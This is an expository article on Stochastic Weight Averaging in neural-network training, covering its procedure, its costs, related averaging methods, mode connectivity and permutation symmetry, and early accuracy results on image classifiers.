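# Stochastic Weight Averaging and whether averaged weights can lie where gradient descent cannot reach

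## What is Stochastic Weight Averaging, and how is it carried out?

Stochastic Weight Averaging (SWA) is a way of finishing the training of a neural network. Training produces a long sequence of slightly different versions of the network, and most people keep the last one. In SWA, the user instead saves several versions from late in a single run and keeps the arithmetic mean of their weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the averaged network classified new images more accurately than a conventionally trained one. The averaging takes a few lines of code and does not affect the training run.

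### Weights, loss and noisy steps

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, called weights. The weights determine what the network computes, and a full set of them can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. With only two weights, that space is like an ordinary map, where one weight gives the distance east and the other gives the distance north.

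The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. On the two-weight map, it is the height of the ground. Training moves the weights toward low ground, but the goal is a low error on examples kept out of training (the test data). The point that is best for the training examples is rarely exactly the best for the test data.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) looks for low ground in small steps. At each step it takes a random handful of training examples, a batch, works out which way the loss on that batch slopes, and moves every weight a little way downhill. In symbols, with w for the weights, L_i for the loss on batch number i, ∇ for the slope in every direction at once, and α for the learning rate, a step is

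w ← w − α ∇L_i(w)

The learning rate sets how far a given slope moves the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, a slope of 4 moves a weight by 0.4. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples and usually takes hundreds of steps. An iterate is the set of weights after any step, and a checkpoint is a saved iterate.

The slope on a batch is only an estimate of the slope on all the data, and the error, called batch noise, remains even where the loss is lowest. Take a network with a single weight w and two training examples, whose losses are (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Their average is lowest at w = 2, where the full slope is zero. But a batch with only the first example has a slope of 2 there, and a batch with only the second has a slope of −2. A step from w = 2 therefore ends at 1.8 or 2.2 with a learning rate of 0.1, and at 1.98 or 2.02 with a learning rate of 0.01. If the learning rate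 stays constant, the weight keeps moving around 2 for as long as training lasts.

One remedy is to lower the learning rate towards the end of the run, which shrinks the hops. This is called decay, and nearly all conventional training uses it. Another is to leave the hops alone and average many of the points where they land, which gives a value close to 2. SWA takes the second approach, although in a real network it is much less clear than in this example what the average is close to.

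A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. Curvature is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. If the loss at a distance d from the minimum is ½hd², the curvature is h, and moving 0.1 away raises the loss by 0.005 when h is 1 but by 0.5 when h is 100. The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction, much as a bathtub is steep up the sides but almost level along its length. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, contains the curvature in every direction. Researchers call high curvature sharp and low curvature flat.

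The remaining word is basin, and here usage is slack. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, observed that many authors apply it to any region where the loss is fairly low, and proposed something stricter. Their formal definition asks for a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) in which the loss varies little, with higher loss just outside. In practice they checked the straight line. Given two trained sets of weights a and b, they computed the loss at

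(1 − λ)a + λb

for a series of values of λ between 0 and 1. If the loss stays low all the way, a and b pass as members of the same basin; if it rises markedly somewhere between them, a loss barrier separates them. Two spots on one valley floor pass the test, and two spots with a ridge between them fail it. The test matters for averaging in a very direct way, since the mean of a and b is simply the point at λ = ½.

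### The procedure

SWA begins with conventional training. Izmailov and colleagues defined a network's budget as the number of epochs after which conventional training stops improving it. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, the budget was 200 epochs. They trained conventionally for about 75% of the budget and used the resulting weights as the starting point for SWA. This fraction can vary. For two larger networks, they trained for the full budget before running SWA, and for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they downloaded finished networks and trained them for ten more epochs. SWA can also start from random weights and use one fixed learning rate throughout, but they advised against this because starting from a pretrained network gives faster and steadier results.

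Next, the learning rate stops falling. The conventional schedule for VGG-16 held the rate at 0.05 for half of the training budget, lowered it linearly to 0.0005 by the 90% mark, and left it there. SWA instead continues from the 75% mark at a constant 0.01. This is lower than the conventional schedule's rate at that point, about 0.019, but twenty times its final rate. For ResNet-164, a much deeper classifier, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the constant rate was 0.05, higher than the roughly 0.038 that the conventional schedule would have reached at the same mark. The team compared a range of rates on that network and found that a value between the conventional schedule's largest and smallest rates usually worked best.

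A cyclical learning rate is the alternative to a constant one. The rate falls in a straight line from a high value α₁ to a low value α₂ over a cycle of c steps, and then jumps back up:

α(i) = (1 − t)α₁ + tα₂, where t = (((i − 1) mod c) + 1) / c

With α₁ = 0.05, α₂ = 0.01 and an unrealistically short cycle of four steps, the rate runs 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, and then 0.04 again. Earlier cyclical schedules climbed back gradually. Izmailov and colleagues preferred the jump because they cared more about covering ground than about the quality of each individual checkpoint. For PyramidNet, one of the two larger networks, they used α₁ = 0.05, α₂ = 0.001 and a cycle of three epochs; on ImageNet the rate fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 within each single epoch. (The formula counts c in batches while the reported settings count it in epochs. Read as a cycle of one batch, the ImageNet setting would give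 a constant rate of α₂ and no cycle at all.)

The learning-rate schedule also determines when to save checkpoints. The user saves one at the end of every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the end of every cycle, when the rate is lowest, if it is cyclical. By the end of a cycle, a stretch of small steps has partly reduced the noise in the weights, so each checkpoint is a decent network by itself. Checkpoints from a constant rate are individually worse but more spread out, and in the team's comparison, the averaged weights reached a good result in fewer epochs with the more aggressive constant rates.

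Nobody has to store all these checkpoints, because a mean can be kept up to date as its members arrive. If m is the mean so far, n the number of weight sets already in it, and w the new checkpoint, the update is

m ← (n·m + w) / (n + 1)

Suppose a network has two weights and a training run yields the checkpoints (1, 5), (4, 2) and (1, 2). The running mean starts at (1, 5), moves to (2.5, 3.5) after the second checkpoint, and ends at (2, 3) after the third.

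| New checkpoint | n before the update | Running mean after it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 0 | (1, 5) |
| (4, 2) | 1 | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (1, 2) | 2 | (2, 3) |

In the last row, for instance, the first coordinate is (2 × 2.5 + 1) / 3 = 2. Each checkpoint counts for one third of the final mean. Now let the loss be a round bowl with its bottom at (2, 3.5), where the loss at any point is its squared distance from the bottom. The three checkpoints have losses of 3.25, 6.25 and 3.25, and their mean has a loss of 0.25. This example favors the method, though, because in a bowl of any shape the loss at the mean of several points can never exceed the average loss of those points. That isn't guaranteed for the loss of a neural network.

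PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, implements the method slightly differently from the original description. In the published algorithm, the running mean starts as a copy of the pretrained weights, which therefore count as its first member. In PyTorch's averaging module, documented in *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils*, the mean starts as a copy of the first weights the user supplies. The example in the documentation trains for 300 epochs and supplies weights once per epoch, only after epoch 160, so the pretrained weights do not enter the mean. Leaving them out would barely change a mean of fifty checkpoints but would considerably change a mean of three. PyTorch also moves the learning rate to its new constant value gradually, over ten epochs by default, whereas the original algorithm switches immediately.

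Many image networks need one more step after averaging because they contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's intermediate values (its activations) using their mean and standard deviation. During training, these layers compute the statistics from each batch and keep running estimates for later use. The averaged network has different weights and therefore different activations, so the estimates gathered for the checkpoints do not match it. To collect new statistics, the user passes the training data through the averaged network once without changing its weights. Networks without such layers, including most language models, can skip this step.

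### What it costs

SWA keeps one extra copy of the weights in memory. Izmailov and colleagues estimate that this increases memory use by on the order of 10%, even for large networks, because activations take up far more memory during training than weights do. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) report that the extra copy takes 90.43 MB for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 23.7 million weights. They add that a second copy may not fit in memory during training for the very largest models. Teams that train such models can save checkpoints to disk and average them afterwards.

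The added time is smaller still. Updating the mean takes one weighted sum per epoch, and each of the hundreds of gradient steps in that epoch already includes an operation of about the same size. The batch-normalisation pass then goes through the data once at the end. After that the user keeps only the mean, which is as large and as fast as any single checkpoint. Needing only one network for prediction was a good part of the original motivation. SWA grew out of Fast Geometric Ensembling, which also collects several networks from one run with a cyclical learning rate but averages their predictions instead of their weights, so with k networks every prediction takes k times as much computation.

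### Older and newer relatives

Averaging iterates predates SWA by about thirty years, and several versions are in use today. They differ mainly in how much each past iterate contributes to the average.

| Method | Which weights enter | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Ruppert averaging | every iterate since the start, k in all | 1/k |
| SWA | n checkpoints from the last part of the run, at a constant or cyclical learning rate | 1/n |
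| Exponential moving average (EMA) | every iterate at which the user updates the mean | (1 − β)βʲ for the one j updates back |
| Latest Weight Averaging (LAWA) | the k latest checkpoints | 1/k, and zero for anything older |
| Pre-trained Model Average (PMA) | N evenly spaced checkpoints of a language model | usually 1/N |

David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990 each proposed returning the mean of all iterates instead of the last one, and Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved the central theorem in 1992. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, states it for a loss with a unique minimum x\*. If x̄ is the mean of the first k iterates, then under suitable conditions on the step sizes and the smoothness of the loss, √k(x̄ − x\*) converges to a normal distribution around zero as k grows, with the smallest spread any method can achieve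 on that problem. The error of the mean therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

Averaging was attractive in practice because it allows long steps. *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima* (Dippon and Renz, 1997) showed this for a related family of methods. With longer steps than usual, a weighted mean still converged at the best possible rate, and the user did not need to know the lowest curvature of the loss in advance.

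This theory doesn't settle the matter for neural networks, for two reasons. First, it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, or at least a single minimum, and a network's loss has neither property. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped along the stretch that SGD covers, which may be true but is an observation rather than a theorem. Second, early iterates distort the average. A starting point 100 units from the minimum still shifts the mean by a tenth of a unit after a thousand steps, and a real run has many bad early points. The usual solution is tail averaging, which averages only the last m iterates. SWA is in effect a tail average that uses one iterate per epoch or cycle, with the learning rate deliberately kept high so that the iterates keep moving.

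The exponential moving average thins out the past more smoothly. Each update keeps a fraction β of the old mean and adds a little of the new weights:

m ← βm + (1 − β)w

With β = ½, the EMA of the three checkpoints above starts at (1, 5) and moves to (2.5, 3.5) and then (1.75, 2.75), which gives the checkpoints shares of a quarter, a quarter and a half. In practice β is much closer to 1. Morales-Brotons and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.9999 as the usual range, so the mean covers roughly the last ten to ten thousand updates, by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − β). They updated the mean at every sixteenth step and found no difference from updating it at every step. An EMA is available throughout training, so the user can monitor it, stop when it performs best, and keep several with different values of β at once. In the researchers' tests on CIFAR-100, the EMAs with the longest memory failed outright when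 they used running batch-normalisation statistics, but recovered once the researchers recomputed the statistics from the data.

SWA and EMA are nearly the same arithmetically, but Izmailov and colleagues reported that an EMA did no better than conventional training. This is probably because they combined the EMA with a learning rate that decays almost to nothing. Once the iterates stop moving, every average of recent iterates is the same point, regardless of how much each one counts. Morales-Brotons and colleagues also let the rate decay, but they stopped when the EMA performed best. This was always before three quarters of the planned epochs had passed, while the rate was still fairly high, and the resulting EMA matched or beat conventional training. The distance between the iterates seems to matter more than how much each one counts in the average.

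Sliding windows came into use with larger models. Kaddour (2022), in *Stop Wasting My Time!*, wanted to save computing time in the middle of a run, when the weights are still moving and an average over all past checkpoints would lag behind. LAWA keeps the checkpoints from the ends of the k latest epochs in a queue, drops the oldest when a new one arrives, and averages those in the queue. Kaddour used k = 6 by default and got worse results with more than 16. A simple average also worked better than an exponential one. LAWA needs k copies of the weights where SWA needs one, but they can be kept in ordinary memory or on disk until the average is evaluated. Kaddour noticed little difference between recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics and copying them from the latest checkpoint, perhaps because six neighbouring checkpoints are so similar.

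How long the window should be depends on what the learning rate is doing. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tried LAWA and EMA on seven tasks, from speech recognition to translation, mostly with a decaying learning rate. They found that a LAWA window of about 1% of the run reached a target score soonest, and that much shorter or longer windows reduced the benefit. Standard SWA averages over the last quarter of the run, but it has a different aim. Ajroldi and colleagues were testing how early an average can reach a fixed target while the weights are still improving, and under those conditions old checkpoints make the average worse.

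For language models, the method closest to SWA is the Pre-trained Model Average. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, applied it to models with up to 200 billion weights. Because a training run at this scale may never go through its data twice, the team spaced its checkpoints by tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of epochs. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token, and about 80 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion weights. The team settled on ten checkpoints as a compromise between quality and computing resources, and took most of them from the long middle phase of training, when the learning rate is constant. Since the checkpoints were evenly spaced and averaged with equal shares, the procedure is essentially SWA.

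The ByteDance team also compared ways of dividing the average among checkpoints. Early in the run, at 204 billion tokens, shares that rose linearly from the oldest checkpoint to the newest worked best. Later the differences faded, and the team chose equal shares because they are simple and stable. The exponential variant is harder to judge because the paper's recursion starts the running mean from the oldest checkpoint. With ten checkpoints and 90% of the old mean kept at each update, that checkpoint retains 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the total, so the average hardly emphasizes recent weights. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which writes LAWA, EMA and PMA as one formula with different shares, also supports equal shares. They gave the lowest and steadiest loss on a language model of 124 million weights, with eight checkpoints 500 steps apart.

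*Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on combining trained networks, treats Polyak averaging and EMA as special cases of model merging in which the models are consecutive checkpoints and a schedule sets each one's share of the average in advance. That description fits the whole family of methods. None of them, as described here, feeds the average back into training, so SGD never starts from the averaged point, and nothing in the procedure requires that SGD could have reached it.

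Izmailov and colleagues believed that SGD at a constant or cyclical learning rate moves around the set of good networks but never reaches its central points, while averaging does. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab raised but did not test the possibility of a stronger obstacle, in which regions of high curvature separate the solutions being averaged and make their mean hard for noisy training to find.

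## Why can separate trained networks be averaged at all?

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks generally does not work. If two networks with the same architecture start training from different random weights, their average often classifies no better than guessing, even when both networks are excellent. SWA avoids this problem because its checkpoints come from one run and share most of their training history.

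The trouble is that a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The mean of two predictions always lies between them, but the mean of two sets of weights can compute something unlike either. A very small network is enough to show it. The network reads one number x and has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation known as ReLU) and multiplies what is left by an output weight. The network then adds the two results. With input weights 1 and −1, and both output weights equal to 1, it computes

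max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|

Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x|. The mean of the two versions has input weights 0 and 0, so it outputs zero for every x. A network a fraction λ of the way along the straight line between the two versions computes |1 − 2λ|·|x|, which is already half the correct output at λ = ¼.

Larger networks have the same freedom many times over. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write a network with one hidden layer as f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and η is an operation such as ReLU. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way changes the weights but leaves the function exactly the same. A layer of m neurons has m! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. Random initial weights favor none of these orders, so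 two independent runs will almost never produce neurons with the same roles in the same order.

### Curved paths between solutions

In 2018 two groups independently found that low-loss paths connect separately trained networks if the paths are allowed to bend. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random weights and kept the results, ŵ₁ and ŵ₂, fixed. They then introduced a third set of weights, θ, to bend the path between them:

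φ(t) = (1 − t)²ŵ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ŵ₂

This is a Bezier curve that starts at ŵ₁ when t = 0, bends towards θ, and ends at ŵ₂ when t = 1. Training starts with θ at the midpoint between ŵ₁ and ŵ₂. Each training step picks a random t, builds the network at φ(t), computes its loss on a batch and moves θ to lower that loss. Over many steps this minimizes the average loss over t. An epoch usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. The group also tried a chain of two straight pieces that meet at θ, with similar results in most cases.

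They tested the method on image classifiers, using CIFAR-100 and its easier sibling CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Network and data | Test error at the worse end (%) | Highest on the straight line (%) | Highest on the Bezier curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
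| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

Guessing gives an error of 90% with ten classes and 99% with a hundred, so some of the straight lines pass through networks that do no better than guessing. For these three CIFAR-10 networks, the curves were only 1.55 to 2.13 times as long as the straight line. Two chains with the same ends, which were 50 units apart, had their bends almost 30 units from each other, so the curves are not unique. The finding also held for a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity, a measure of error, was about 79 at the ends, at most 84 on the curve, and as high as 616 on the straight line.

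The other group, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from molecular physics, the Automated Nudged Elastic Band (AutoNEB). Garipov and colleagues had minimized the average loss along the path, whereas AutoNEB aims to minimize the highest loss. It begins with a few intermediate networks, or pivots, spaced equally along the straight line. At each pivot it computes the slope of the loss and discards the part that points along the path, so that the pivot can move sideways to reduce the loss but can't slide towards one of the ends. After every move it spaces the pivots evenly again. After 1,000 or 2,000 steps it measures the loss at nine places between each pair of neighboring pivots and adds new pivots where the loss bulges. The group ran 14 such cycles per path, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.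 Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network once.

Draxler and colleagues took ten solutions for each architecture. Where the direct path between two solutions was poor, they routed around it through other solutions, since a path from A to B and another from B to C make a path from A to C. For a 100-layer DenseNet, an image classifier with many connections between distant layers, the training loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0005 at the ends to 0.0026 at the highest point of the path, and the test error from 4.9% to 5.1%. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the loss rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and the error from 30.3% to 32.4%. "Essentially no barriers" seems fair for the first and a little generous for the second, where the loss grows sevenfold. The peak losses are upper bounds, though, since a better search might find a lower path. In plain convolutional networks, the barriers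 shrank as the group added width and especially depth.

Draxler and colleagues suggested that spare capacity is what opens these paths, and the two-neuron network illustrates their argument well. With only two neurons, no path between the swapped versions avoids errors. Both input weights have to change sign, and when one of them is at zero, the remaining neuron responds only to positive x or only to negative x. Now add a third neuron with an output weight of zero. Since it contributes nothing, its input weight can move to −1 at no cost. It then computes the same thing as the second neuron and can gradually take over that neuron's output weight. The second neuron is now silent, so its input weight can move to 1, after which it takes over from the first neuron. The first neuron moves to −1 and takes over from the third. The swap is complete, and the network has computed |x| throughout. (Draxler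 and colleagues told this story about a different small network, with neurons named Alice, Bob and Charlie.)

### From averaged predictions to averaged weights

Garipov and colleagues tested how far along a curve one has to go to find a network whose mistakes differ enough for an ensemble to benefit. They averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the pair's error began to fall at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 the pair did as well as an ensemble of two independently trained networks.

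This led to Fast Geometric Ensembling (FGE), which skips finding the curve and needs only one training run. The user trains a network for about 80% of the usual time, then lets the learning rate fall and rise in cycles of two to four epochs. As in SWA with a cyclical rate, the user saves a network whenever the rate is lowest, but FGE averages the saved networks' predictions instead of their weights. For a ResNet-164, successive saved networks were about 7 units apart. Snapshot Ensembles, an older method with cycles of 20 to 40 epochs, moved about 40 units between saves.

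In the time it takes to train one ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, FGE reached an error of 20.2%, compared with 21.5% for the single network. For VGG-16, the figures were 25.7% and 27.4%. On ImageNet, running FGE for five epochs from a trained ResNet-50 lowered the error from 23.87% to 23.31%. The networks saved by FGE disagreed with one another on 14.6% of the test images, compared with 20.0% for independently trained networks, but FGE produces many more networks for the same computation.

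Garipov and colleagues then found, to their surprise, that both the training loss and the test error were lower on the straight lines between successive saved networks than at either end. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the test error around three FGE networks and saw that all three lay at the edge of a region of good solutions, with their mean inside it. They therefore averaged the networks' weights instead of their predictions.

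A little algebra explains why the two averages can be so similar. Let w̄ be the mean of the saved weights wᵢ, and let f(w) be the network's prediction for some image. If the wᵢ are close together, then

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄)·(wᵢ − w̄)

Averaging both sides over i removes the last term, because the differences wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero. The average of the networks' predictions is therefore roughly the prediction of the network with the averaged weights. The leading error grows with the square of the weights' distances from w̄, so it can be harmless for nearby weights from one run but ruin the approximation for two networks trained separately.

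### A curved path is not enough

SWA grew out of work on mode connectivity, but mode connectivity doesn't explain why averaging works. Mode connectivity concerns curved paths between networks, and the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them. A curve joins the VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, but the network halfway along the straight line does no better than guessing.

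Averaging two networks requires linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between them. With three or more networks, this is not quite sufficient, because the loss can be low along all three sides of a triangle but not at its center. Only a convex basin of the kind that Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang defined rules this out. Low loss at the mean also doesn't imply that the mean is better than the individual networks.

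According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers commonly see linear mode connectivity between two networks when the neurons of one have been reordered to match the other, or when the two share an early part of their training.

### Reordering the neurons

If mismatched neurons were the only obstacle, matching them would make it possible to average any two solutions. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) made a conjecture they acknowledged was bold, that for wide enough networks, most solutions SGD finds would lie in one basin after their neurons were suitably reordered.

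Entezari and colleagues could not try every ordering of a real network's neurons, so their main evidence was indirect. They randomly shuffled the neurons of a single trained network to make artificial "solutions", whose barriers disappear by construction when the shuffling is undone. They then compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between independently trained networks. Over more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers responded similarly to changes in width, depth and data. This is what we would expect if the conjecture were true, but barriers of similar height could have other causes. They proved the conjecture only for networks with a single wide hidden layer at random initialization. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) extended the theory to networks with several fully connected layers.

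In direct tests, however, Git Re-Basin, the best-known method for matching neurons, removed the barrier only in networks with one particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width, according to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that averaging two imperfectly matched neurons gives a signal that varies less than either original. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this collapse and credits later work with repairing it by rescaling the signals after averaging. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, reordering neurons covers only some of the ways to rewrite a network without changing its function, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also allows rotations and other invertible transformations of a layer's internal values.

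The conjecture fails for at least some narrow networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) analyzes networks of two ReLU neurons on specially built data with d input dimensions. Their perfect solutions form 2ᵈ separate pieces, and reordering the neurons reduces these to 2ᵈ⁻¹. The |x| network is the case d = 1, where reordering leaves a single piece, but with d = 4 it leaves eight. For ordinary image classifiers, Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remain after matching in ResNet-20s of standard and double width. More width helps in practice, but *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that the general results on width do not guarantee a low-loss straight line.

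Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, propose a weaker conjecture, in which special "star" solutions are connected to all other solutions by straight, low-loss paths after reordering. They trained such a solution against 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then measured the barriers between it and five new networks. The average barrier was 0.08, compared with 0.38 between two ordinary solutions.

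Even when matching works well, the result looks different from SWA, where the mean itself is the useful network. Kiss and colleagues matched pairs of ResNet-20 networks of 16 times the usual width and moved one network a tenth of the way towards the other. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, then fell as the network moved closer to the midpoint.

Another option is to prevent the mismatch. Bürgin and colleagues studied networks in which the designer permanently fixes some weights, so that each neuron can do some jobs more easily than others. If these differences are large enough on the data the network sees, the same neurons take on the same jobs in independent runs, and the networks' layers can be merged without any matching. Checkpoints from a single run have a similar advantage without this design, since they all come from the same neurons in the same order.

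### Sharing the start of training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much training two networks must share for the error to stay low on the straight line between them. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained each to the end with its own random order of examples and random distortions of the images. Then they computed the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They defined instability as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends, and counted anything below two percentage points as stable.

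When they split the copies at the very beginning, the error between them rose to the level of guessing, although both had started from identical weights. The one exception was LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than a point. Later splits gave a very different result. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was stable from 2,000 steps on, which is 3% of its training, and VGG-16 from 1,000 steps, or 1.5%. On ImageNet it took longer: 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3, another image classifier. (Those two figures are for test error. On the training data ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split the team tried.)

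Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies that split late stay linearly connected only because they have less time to drift apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, they gave every pair a full-length training run after the split, restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning, and the results were indistinguishable from those without the extra training. So something about the weights themselves changes early in training, and after that the random choices in SGD no longer determine which linearly connected region the run ends in.

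What changes is less clear. One possibility is the top singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions in which a layer amplifies its input most. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that copies with no shared early training had neither linear connectivity nor matching top singular vectors, even when their training was otherwise identical. This is a correlation, and a third factor could cause both. Low loss on the line between copies may also not be all that matters. When Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the splitting experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, some later splits still produced a peak in curvature along the line but no peak in loss.

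In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all the randomness. They trained both copies on the same batches in the same order and disturbed one copy once, by a chosen amount at a chosen time. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization produced a barrier at the end of training. The same disturbances had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a very large disturbance, a tenth the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Using a shallower, wider network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, but disturbances at initialization still produced barriers.

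Kwok and colleagues also tried matching the two copies' neurons, but it made no difference. They concede that a better matching method might have helped, though the one they used does reduce barriers between networks with different initial weights. They think the two copies had learned different functions. If so, neuron order only partly explains why separately trained networks are hard to average.

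Fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further on a new task, starts long after this sensitive period. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), states as a general rule that fine-tuned models stay in the basin of the model they came from. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports no significant barrier on the straight line between copies of one language model trained with two very different algorithms. But Kwok and colleagues found exceptions to the rule when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training. On two of the tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint gave the largest barriers.

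SWA normally starts at about 75% of the training budget, well after every image classifier that Frankle and colleagues tested had become stable on the test data. Their experiment makes SWA's success unsurprising, but it doesn't test SWA directly, because their copies finished with a low learning rate, while SWA saves its checkpoints when the rate is still high.

### When a run leaves its region

In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) examined the effects of a high learning rate. They began with a model of the whole landscape in which low-loss weights form many intersecting slabs, which they call wedges. Each wedge is long in most directions and thin in the remaining few.

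In three dimensions, the wedges could be the three flat planes on which one coordinate is zero, and the loss could be the distance to the nearest plane. The points (0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0) both have a loss of zero, but they lie on different planes, and their mean, (1, 2, 1), has a loss of 1. A path between them through (0, 2, 0), where the two planes meet, keeps the loss at zero. The loss is therefore high on the straight line between the points and low on a path with one bend, as Garipov and colleagues had found in real networks. The mean of two points on the same plane also lies on that plane, so its loss is zero.

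Fort and Jastrzebski built the model to fit observations like these, so the agreement alone is weak evidence for it. But they also drew new predictions from it and tested them on small image classifiers. If wedges intersect, low-loss surfaces should join more than two solutions at a time, and they found surfaces that joined up to ten. Along a path between two solutions, the predicted labels changed steadily up to the middle and then stayed constant, which fits the idea that each wedge holds its own family of functions.

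They predicted that SWA would fail if the learning rate was high enough to carry the weights from one wedge to another between checkpoints. They tested this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a cyclical learning rate. The averaged network performed well when the maximum rate was low, but did worse than a single checkpoint when it was high. Averaging the predictions of the high-rate checkpoints still worked.

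The size of the disturbance most likely explains the apparent conflict with Frankle and colleagues, whose copies stayed connected whatever the random noise. They used standard learning rates, and Kwok and colleagues showed that a large enough disturbance can still create a barrier halfway through training. A run seems to stay in its region only if its steps are small enough. SWA needs a learning rate high enough to spread the checkpoints out but low enough to keep them in one region, which is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that intermediate rates worked best.

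## How much does averaging improve results?

Averaging can produce a better network at the end of a run of fixed length, and it can reach a given score earlier than the ordinary weights do. Papers often treat these benefits as one, but the second can occur without the first. Suppose the ordinary weights reach 75% accuracy at the end of a 100-epoch run, while the average reaches 75% after 78 epochs and stays there. Averaging saves 22 epochs for a user who only needs 75%, but it does not improve the final accuracy for a user who trains for all 100 epochs anyway.

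The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Averaging easily beats a checkpoint taken at a high learning rate, but hardly anyone would use that checkpoint as a finished network. A network whose learning rate has decayed almost to zero is harder to beat. A fair comparison also gives both networks the same amount of training, which the first SWA results only partly did.

### The 2018 results

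Izmailov and colleagues reported test accuracy for several image classifiers, with three runs per figure. One budget is the length of conventional training.

| Network and data | Conventional, 1 budget (%) | SWA, 1 budget (%) | SWA, 1.5 budgets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
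| PyramidNet-272, CIFAR-100 | 83.41 | – | 84.16 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 96.93 | – | 97.12 |

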